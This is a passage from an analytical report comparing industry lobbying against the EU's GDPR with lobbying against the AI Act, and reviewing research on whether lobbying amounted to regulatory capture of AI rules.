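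The savings are also surprisingly large compared with earlier cost estimates. In 2021, Renda and colleagues expected the high-risk requirements to cost €347 million to €726 million across the EU in 2025. A saving of €433 million would be more than half of even the upper figure, a large share for amendments that the Commission called technical. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 total excludes certification and quality management. But the Commission may have underestimated the cost when it wanted to pass the law, or overestimated the savings when it wanted to simplify it.

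*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, calls the savings estimates for the wider package simplistic and one-sided. The criticism applies, for example, to the proposal to stop registering exempted systems, which would reduce companies' paperwork but also the information available to the public.

The Commission also expected to need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the AI Office's new tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work. It argued that national authorities would need fewer people, because they would no longer supervise the systems that the AI Office took over.

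## The precedent of lobbying against the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see it or have it deleted, and requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using it. The Commission proposed the law in January 2012, lawmakers adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Many of the companies and trade associations that lobbied on the AI Act had earlier opposed parts of the GDPR, and researchers have had years to study what they achieved.

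### The campaign against the 2012 proposal

The Commission consulted the public in 2009 and 2011, before drafting the law. In *The Politics of Datafication*, a Helsinki dissertation, Hildén (2019) compares each version of the law with lobbyists' position papers and finds that business groups dominated both consultations, but the draft was closer to what civil society wanted. Two of the draft's new rights, to have data erased and to move it to another service, had appeared in a 2009 paper from the consumer group BEUC. The draft also required explicit consent and allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide turnover.

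Companies lobbied against the GDPR in a way that the head of the EU's group of privacy regulators called "extremely aggressive". In *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, Rossi (2018) describes how they hired Brussels insiders such as Erika Mann, who led Facebook's team and had been a member of the European Parliament for 15 years. DigitalEurope complained of "useless paper trails", and AmCham EU asked for changes to keep Europe "a desirable place to do business", which Rossi reads as a threat to invest elsewhere.

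The US government supported the industry's campaign against the GDPR. Its ambassador to the EU warned in December 2012 that the law would slow global trade, a Commerce Department official told members of Parliament that it would cost jobs, and a Justice Department official said it would make crime harder to fight.

These warnings were mostly general, but in later campaigns companies paid for numerical forecasts. SOMO reports that Google funded a study in which the think tank ECIPE predicted that the EU's planned rules for online platforms would eliminate 2 million jobs and reduce GDP by €85 billion. ECIPE published the study before the Commission had published its proposals, so the researchers had no public text to work from. The €31 billion claim about the AI Act, by contrast, started from a published draft.

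### LobbyPlag and the copied amendments

By May 2013 members of Parliament had tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the GDPR. Marco Maas and a group of activists, including the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, set up the website LobbyPlag to find out where the wording came from. They collected 76 leaked lobby papers and compared them word for word with the amendments. They also judged that 1,263 amendments would weaken privacy, 943 would strengthen it and 953 were neutral.

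Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reported that dozens of amendments matched corporate papers exactly. In the UK, the figures for three British Conservatives attracted the most attention. According to Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*, a campaigners' briefing, lobby text appeared in 25% of Malcolm Harbour's amendments, 24% of Sajjad Karim's and 23% of Giles Chichester's.

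Five members on two committees proposed a definition of "pseudonymous data" identical to AmCham EU's. Data is pseudonymous when a code replaces the name. If a shop replaced its customers' names with numbers but kept their postcodes, birth dates and purchases, somebody could often still work out who they are. If the law set lighter rules for such data, companies could escape many of their duties by swapping names for codes. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, listed this definition among the copied passages that Parliament's internal market committee adopted in its advisory opinion.

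Harbour told The Independent that he had "consulted extensively". Maas thought that some members didn't know what they were signing, and described a German member who had no idea where the wording of his own amendment came from. On the left, Greens and Pirates also copied text from EDRi and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, though the Green member Eva Lichtenberger said that industry sent far more proposals than NGOs did.

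Copying is good evidence of where a sentence came from, but a member may copy a sentence because it says what he already thinks. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, warned at the time that counting lobbyists' amendments was a "rather simplistic" way to understand the politics. Most amendments also fail. Hildén used plagiarism software to search for phrases of six words or more that the leaked papers shared with the changes Parliament eventually adopted. The largest overlap, 16%, was with EDRi's paper. The overlap with AmCham EU's paper was 12%, but much of that was wording that both texts had taken from the Commission. Hildén then read the two documents and found one passage close enough to call plagiarism. The software could not detect deletions, which are often what a lobbyist wants most.

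### Whether Snowden saved the law

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting data held by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. Rossi argues that the leak rescued the GDPR. The argument builds on the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", in which business has the most power over issues that voters ignore. On those issues, politicians rely on companies' expertise, and nobody punishes them for it.

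Rossi counted articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers of the five largest EU countries from January 2012 to March 2014, and found that the leaks tripled the coverage. The politics changed too. A week before the leaks, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member leading Parliament's work on the law, had complained that all they were doing was "to water down existing law". Afterwards the conservative negotiator Axel Voss joined a call for a clause against American surveillance. In October 2013 the lead committee approved a strict text by 48 votes to 1. Albrecht said that, to everybody's surprise, the committee had taken two hours to accept his amendments strengthening the law. The full Parliament backed the text by 621 votes to 11 in March 2014.

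An analysis of 103 organisations and politicians, cited by Hildén, supports part of this. It found that the coalition for the GDPR was smaller and looser than its opponents before June 2013, and larger and tighter afterwards. The companies were also on the defensive because the scandal was about them. DigitalEurope's director complained that the Commission was using "PRISM-gate", named after one surveillance programme, to push its law through.

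But much of the evidence that companies were winning before June 2013 consists of tabled amendments and the opinions of advisory committees. The lead committee had not voted, and Albrecht, who sided with the privacy advocates, was in charge of the compromises. Without Snowden, Parliament might have adopted a weaker text, but probably not one as weak as the amendments suggest.

Parliament shared lawmaking power with the Council, which took until June 2015 to agree its position. Rossi's interviewees named Germany, Sweden and the UK as the main opponents there in spring 2013. Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly backed the law after the leaks, but in December 2013 an anonymous source told Der Spiegel that Germany was still holding it up. According to Hildén, the Council's text was closer to business positions than Parliament's, and where the two differed, the Council usually won.

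| Request | Who made it | In Parliament's text? | In the Council's text? | In the final law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate category for pseudonymous data | AmCham EU, BSA, Yahoo | Yes | No | No |
| Some duties apply only if the risk is high | AmCham EU and a group of company privacy officers | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" instead of "explicit" consent | Microsoft, AmCham EU, market researchers | No | Yes | Yes |
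| Privacy by default | BEUC, privacy regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A role for trade unions in negotiating workplace data rules | Trade unions | Yes | No | Left to national law |

The table, drawn from Hildén, fits poorly with LobbyPlag's account as well as Rossi's. Five members copied one request, which made it famous, and it got into Parliament's text but then failed. The two business requests that succeeded came in through the Council, where copying was much harder to detect. Bits of Freedom obtained lobby letters to the Dutch government and found clear similarities with the government's position, but conceded that officials might have decided before the letters came.

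The Snowden leaks did affect the final law. Article 48, which Parliament proposed, restricts companies from handing data to foreign authorities without an international agreement. The maximum fine also doubled from the Commission's 2% of turnover to 4%, so the Council did not get a generally weaker law. *Explaining the Emergence of European Data Protection Norms* gives most of the credit to the EU's own institutions, which had been developing privacy law since the 1990s, and treats the leaks as a shock that helped them. That account fits the timing better, since the strict draft came 17 months before the leaks.

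### Which companies were on which side

Atikcan and Chalmers (2019), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, found that industry was divided over the GDPR, whereas most accounts set industry against citizens. They sorted lobbying organisations by economic sector and found that firms in finance and retail had particular reasons to oppose the law, but a large and varied group of firms with "superior lobbying firepower" supported it.

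Hildén's results suggest how both accounts could be right. Nearly all companies wanted one European law to replace 28 national ones, but many of them also wanted it to impose weaker duties. A researcher who asks whether firms supported the GDPR will therefore find more supporters than one who checks their positions on each article. Telecoms companies also liked that the law would bind their American competitors. The big technology companies got less harmonisation than they had hoped for because the Council added dozens of national exceptions. Hildén thinks national publishers and direct marketers gained the most from the Council's draft.

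Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, used the Transparency Register to compare business and civil-society groups with an interest in privacy. The average business group had only slightly more money and staff than the average NGO, but there were so many more business groups that their combined resources were far greater. *Shifting battlegrounds*, a 2025 study, applied a topic model, which groups documents by the words they share, to every submission to two GDPR consultations. It found that companies changed their arguments over time, and that they began by trying to influence what the law would include.

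### After adoption

On the day the GDPR began to apply, Schrems's organisation noyb and other groups filed complaints with four national regulators. One complaint led to a €50 million fine for Google in France, which commentators calculated was about four hours of its revenue. The finding that Google had obtained consent unlawfully mattered more than the money. Hildén also describes Google pushing publishers to collect consent on its behalf and carry the liability, and thinks large platforms gained an advantage because they can ask their own users for consent directly.

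Industry-supported researchers kept forecasting harm. ITIF (2019) wrote that the consent rules would be "exceptionally detrimental" to an economy built on AI. Economists have since tried to measure the effects. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (Johnson, 2022) reviewed their work and found that most studies documented some harm to firms. The companies' warnings about costs therefore had some basis. As with the AI Act, the benefits to the public are harder to measure.

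Lobbyists meanwhile turned to the ePrivacy Regulation, a companion law on cookies and confidential communications. It stalled, and there is unusually direct evidence that lobbying contributed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a document from a court case in which Google wrote that it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the law, working behind the scenes with other companies. Google may have overstated its influence, since telecoms companies and publishers also opposed the law. No comparable evidence has emerged about the AI Act, so researchers have had to infer lobbyists' success from the texts.

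### Reopening the GDPR in 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to both the AI Act and the GDPR. The GDPR proposal revived, in a stronger form, the idea of looser rules for pseudonymous data. Under a change almost identical to one DigitalEurope had requested, data would not count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the people in it, even if another company could.

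The Commission's proposal matched the lobbying less closely on the right to see one's own data. Google had asked the German government to let companies refuse requests that took "disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed to let them refuse people who abused the right for purposes other than data protection, a change that the German government wanted. The campaign groups count this as a lobbying success for big technology companies, although the Commission's test was the person's motive rather than the company's workload.

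The most valuable change for developers of general-purpose models concerns training: the Commission proposed letting companies treat AI development as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent, although people could still object. CCIA and DigitalEurope had both asked for this. Privacy regulators had already issued an opinion on the subject, but CCIA wanted something firmer because the opinion was not binding.

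In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi welcomed a first Council compromise in March that removed several of the proposed changes it considered most dangerous. Members of Parliament tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and gdpr-omnibus.eu's *Data Privacy Ranking* now rates them much as LobbyPlag did, with the Greens again scoring well. On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position ahead of trilogue negotiations. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position would keep the current definition of personal data, add wording on pseudonymisation and make AI training easier.

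Few were satisfied with the agreement. noyb's *AI* (2026) called the training clause "digital expropriation". *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, complained that the Council was retreating from simplification. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favoured reform, objected that governments were cutting the law's text while leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings had caused the problems. Ireland's minister Helen McEntee, whose government chaired the talks, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

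The Council softened a strict Commission proposal in 2015 and resisted a lenient one in 2026. Attachment to existing law explains both positions better than sympathy for business does, because "unambiguous" consent came from the 1995 directive and the definition of personal data that the Council kept in 2026 came from the GDPR.

### How far the comparison with the AI Act goes

| | GDPR | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
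|---|---|---|
| Companies' main arguments | Paperwork, lost jobs and investment; tie duties to risk | Lost competitiveness; regulate uses instead of models |
| Governments that helped them | US; Germany, Sweden and the UK | US; France, Germany and Italy |
| Shock during the negotiations | Snowden's leaks, 17 months after the proposal | ChatGPT, 19 months after the proposal |
| European companies | On both sides | Mistral and Aleph Alpha prominent among opponents |
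| Details left for later | Opinions of privacy regulators; national exceptions | Code of practice, guidelines and standards |

The campaigns against the GDPR and the AI Act were most alike in their arguments. Companies said that each law would burden the economy without making people much safer, and they wanted a large part in judging the risks themselves. Both times, Parliament wanted the stricter text and the governments softened it.

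Snowden's leaks made American technology companies look like accomplices to spying, so it was embarrassing for politicians to take their side. ChatGPT alarmed people too, but it also made AI look like an industry that Europe had to be part of. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told SOMO that the conversation moved "from safety to fear of falling behind". Under the quiet-politics theory, the attention should have weakened the companies. It may have done so in Parliament, which added duties for foundation models in 2023, but three large governments still moved towards the industry's position that November.

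One reason is that some of the companies lobbying against the AI Act's rules were European. In 2013 Albrecht said that companies, mainly large Silicon Valley ones, were behind more than 80% of the amendments suggested by outsiders, and the GDPR's supporters made good use of the fact that their opponents were foreign. Ten years later, ministers could support Mistral and Aleph Alpha and say that they were standing up to Silicon Valley.

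A more serious problem with the comparison is who wrote the details. The Commission wanted the power to settle details itself in 26 places in the GDPR, but the Council removed nearly all of these powers. Much of the interpretation went instead to a board of national privacy regulators. Companies had criticised the board's predecessor for making decisions in private. The AI Act left much of the detail to a code whose drafters consulted the developers and needed their signatures, whereas privacy regulators didn't need the signature of a company like Facebook. The GDPR does allow industry codes of conduct, but companies must meet its main obligations whether or not a code exists, and few people would read one to find out what the law requires.

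The delays also came at different stages. Opponents of the GDPR slowed it down before adoption, when a committee postponed its vote and the Council took more than three years. Lawmakers then gave companies two years to prepare, and the law applied on time. The AI Act's opponents made their main push for a delay in 2025, a year after adoption, when some of its duties were weeks from applying. The Commission proposed to reopen the GDPR nine and a half years after its adoption and the AI Act after 18 months. By then, lawmakers could check complaints about the GDPR against seven years of cases from regulators and courts, while the AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply.

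## Studies of whether lobbying changed the rules

Researchers have had much less time to study lobbying on the AI Act than on the GDPR. Most have asked what companies want from AI rules or how they try to get it. Only a few have tried to explain why a rule changed.

### Definitions of regulatory capture

Several of these researchers write about "regulatory capture", a term with more than one meaning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which would count almost any successful lobbying as capture.

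*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a narrower definition by Shapiro, in which capture occurs when agencies "consistently adopt regulatory policies" favoured by the companies they oversee. Other scholars add that the policies must benefit the industry at the public's expense.

If the AI Office lets a developer keep part of a safety report confidential because the developer asked it to, that is capture under the broad definition. Shapiro's definition would require evidence of a pattern of such decisions. The strictest definition would also require evidence that the public was worse off, which is hard to show if the withheld part would have helped attackers.

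*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Carpenter's argument that the fact that a rule matches one group's wishes does not by itself prove regulatory capture.

### What businesses told the Commission in 2020

The best evidence of what companies wanted before the negotiations is in *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which analyses responses to a public consultation that the Commission held from February to June 2020, the year before it proposed the Act. Of the 1,216 responses, the researchers excluded those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anyone they could not identify. That left 505, including 201 from companies and business associations.

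On a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), respondents had rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight. The researchers averaged each set of answers and used a regression model to estimate a typical score for each group.

| Group | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
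| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than everyone else, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on requirements and other businesses 4.22, a gap that could be due to chance. The sample had only 52 technology companies and associations, so the study could easily have missed a modest real difference.

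Businesses based in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors supported requirements less. Their predicted score fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest. This fits the later opposition from French and German start-ups, although Mistral did not exist in 2020.

A company can tick "very important" next to human oversight and still oppose every draft clause that would require it. The trade association CCIA Europe, for instance, used the comment box to warn that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". The researchers' questions also did not cover general-purpose models, so nobody can compare these answers with the rules lawmakers later wrote for those models. Tallberg and colleagues did not claim to measure influence and left its effect on the law to later research.

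### Interviews and news reports

Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no written record. Birhane and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts, mainly about the United States. The experts described companies deciding which problems officials pay attention to, funding academic research, controlling what regulators learn, shaping media coverage, and benefiting from officials' deference to people of high status.

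Gorwa and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests and found more conventional tactics, such as seeking meetings, building coalitions and paying for support. The two lists probably differ because government files contain letters and meeting notes, while an experienced observer is more likely to notice a change in what officials take for granted. Neither research method shows which of these activities changed a rule.

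Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list includes lobbying, political donations and officials taking industry jobs, but also exaggerating what AI can do and "playing victim" (complaining in public that rules are unfair).

Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the Act. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had built up by sharing stories with each other. They had deliberately collected stories about regulation and industry influence, and the results from the two sets are very different:

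| Mechanism | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% of articles | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |

The researchers revealed the difference themselves when they used their own collection to test the list. It shows how much a count of lobbying depends on where someone looks for it. The Reuters figure has the opposite weakness, because a news agency reports what politicians announce and rarely learns who wrote to them beforehand.

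The coding also left a lot of room for judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. One coder classed a partnership between Mistral and the German defence company Helsing as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not. They settled such cases by discussion, and in this one they dropped the label. Another pair of coders might well have arrived at different final counts.

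The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Both arguments also appeared in the campaigns against the AI Act.

Birhane and colleagues write that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or link any mechanism to an outcome. The University of Edinburgh's news release about the study, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, likewise includes a statement that the team "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens losing power. The researchers conclude, much more boldly, that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. But the study counts attempts whether or not they worked, so Sam Altman's 2023 remark about leaving the EU could count as economic coercion even though it did not stop Parliament.

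### What the finished texts reveal

Companies may also gain influence because regulators depend on them. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) argues that the EU relies on large technology companies for expertise and infrastructure, which has made them partners in governing AI as well as companies to be regulated. If so, a company could shape the rules without asking for anything in a meeting, and this influence would not appear in lobbying records.

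As evidence, the researchers compared the Act and the code of practice with the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote in 2019. They examined eight features of each text, including the future it describes, the risks it recognises and the people it makes responsible. They found that the guidelines treated ethics as a continuing public debate and paid attention to society and the environment, while the Act and especially the code turned many of the same concerns into reports, tests and technical procedures.

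That is a fair description of the code, but the code would probably be full of procedures even without industry influence, because it tells companies how to comply with a law, while the guidelines were advice. Oleart and Flores Moleón accept that the three documents are not equivalent. They also treat it as significant that the Act never names the big technology companies, but laws normally define who must comply by their activities, not by name.

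The 2019 guidelines are also a doubtful starting point. The expert group that wrote them included industry representatives, and critics accused the group of "ethics washing", as the article mentions. The researchers go too far when they write that the Act does not acknowledge the environmental impact of AI systems. A narrower criticism would hold, because the Act requires developers to document their models' energy use but not to reduce it.

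The researchers did not examine drafts or contacts between companies and officials. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* points out that their conclusions are an interpretation of the framework, not a finding that companies have displaced regulators.

Tran and colleagues tested one part of the argument about expertise by extracting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations related to AI. If companies gain power by supplying information that officials lack, their comments should contain a lot of it. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal material. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may still have provided better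 information in private, and an engineer can explain how a model works without citing anything.

### Tracing the change of 2023

Process tracing comes closer to testing influence. Researchers reconstruct a decision step by step and check at each step whether the evidence fits one explanation better than its rivals. *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025), a peer-reviewed article on the whole Act, uses this method to explain why protection of fundamental rights rose and fell during the negotiations. It does not focus particularly on lobbying.

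In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) divides the negotiations over the rules for general-purpose models into three periods between June 2022 and December 2023. Wang asks why lawmakers who had resisted heavy lobbying by large multinationals then conceded so much. The paper is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University and has had less scrutiny than peer-reviewed research, but it sets out the argument about small European companies more fully than the campaign groups do.

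The thesis credits Mistral and Aleph Alpha with three advantages. They had access to their own governments that the American companies lacked, officials found their technical information more credible, and they shared the EU's wish for technological independence, which made lighter rules for them look like a European goal. Corporate Europe Observatory had reached a similar conclusion in 2024. *Strategic Governance and Soft Power* (Sabbaghian and Singh, 2025) also studied European AI firms' part in making the rules and raised concerns about unequal access to the process.

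The argument explains the timing well, but Wang overstates the change. Wang says the December deal imposed limited duties on a very few powerful models and only encouraged self-regulation for the rest, but every provider of a general-purpose model has some binding duties. The retreat was therefore smaller than Wang claims, and a less powerful cause could explain it.

Wang also treats the EU's lawmakers as one body that was strict in June and lenient in December. Parliament alone wrote the strict June text, so some softening was likely once it had to negotiate with the national governments, even without Mistral's lobbying.

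One way to compare the explanations is to ask what the final Act would look like if each were the whole story:

| Explanation | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| The European start-ups got their way | No binding rules on models | Binding rules on all general-purpose models |
| Microsoft and Google got their way | Rules only for the most capable models | Risk duties only for those models, but other duties for all |
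| Parliament and the governments split the difference | Something between Parliament's draft and the three governments' plan | Mostly that, though the maximum fine is higher than in either |

Ordinary bargaining is the best explanation of the result, but it doesn't show why France, Germany and Italy began from such an extreme position. The start-ups could have shaped that position, and so had a considerable effect on the result without getting what they asked for.

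Haste is another possible explanation. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, said the arrival of ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios". Lawmakers who write broad duties in a hurry may later find some unworkable and cut them without being lobbied. That could explain some of the cuts, but not why three governments wanted no binding duties on models.

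### Problems the studies share

Nobody can observe what the Act would have looked like without lobbying. In the United States, researchers can compare hundreds of rules, and agencies must consider the public comments they receive. An analysis of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials often mention a comment in order to reject it. Researchers studying the AI Act have only one law to examine, and the closed talks on it left no comparable record.

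A partial substitute would be to compare companies that lobbied for something with others that wanted the same thing but didn't lobby. If both groups got what they wanted equally often, the lobbying probably made little difference. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a study of interest groups in general, notes that little is known about how often groups get what they want without lobbying. None of the studies of the AI Act makes this comparison, perhaps because it is hard to find out what a company wanted if it didn't lobby.

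All of the methods also miss private contacts, including any that consumer groups and AI safety organisations had with officials.

Researchers have also tended to choose cases where they already suspected industry influence. Wang, for example, chose a moment when the rules became weaker. Someone who studied the training-data summary requirement, which large companies failed to keep out of the Act, would form a different view of their power. A good study would select clauses before looking at who won.

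The academic work is less independent of the campaign groups than it looks. Birhane and colleagues observe that most existing research on the capture of AI regulation comes from advocacy and civil society organisations, and they cite Corporate Europe Observatory's documents as showing that companies reduced their safety obligations. Oleart and Flores Moleón use the same group's lobbying figures. An article that repeats such a claim adds no new evidence for it.

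### Disagreements and the test for capture

Consultation responses and news reports both show that businesses prefer lighter rules and argue for them in the name of innovation. Researchers disagree about which companies matter. Oleart and Flores Moleón treat American companies as central and mention Mistral only in passing, whereas Wang thinks the American companies' lobbying failed where that of smaller European companies succeeded. Both accounts could be partly right, since Wang's ends in 2023, while Oleart and Flores Moleón's includes the code of practice, whose drafters held workshops with the big developers.

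Some of what happened meets Dal Bó's broad definition of capture. For example, the chairs of the code limited outside evaluation after providers objected. But their next draft lifted most of those limits, which makes it harder to find capture under Shapiro's test of consistency. The binding duties, the compute threshold and the training-data summary also make it harder, because large companies had opposed all of them.

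Shapiro's definition is also about agencies, but lawmakers wrote the Act. The relevant agency is the AI Office, whose enforcement record is still too short to show a consistent pattern in either direction. The strictest definition also requires evidence that the public is worse off, and nobody has yet measured what the public gained or lost from any of the changes.
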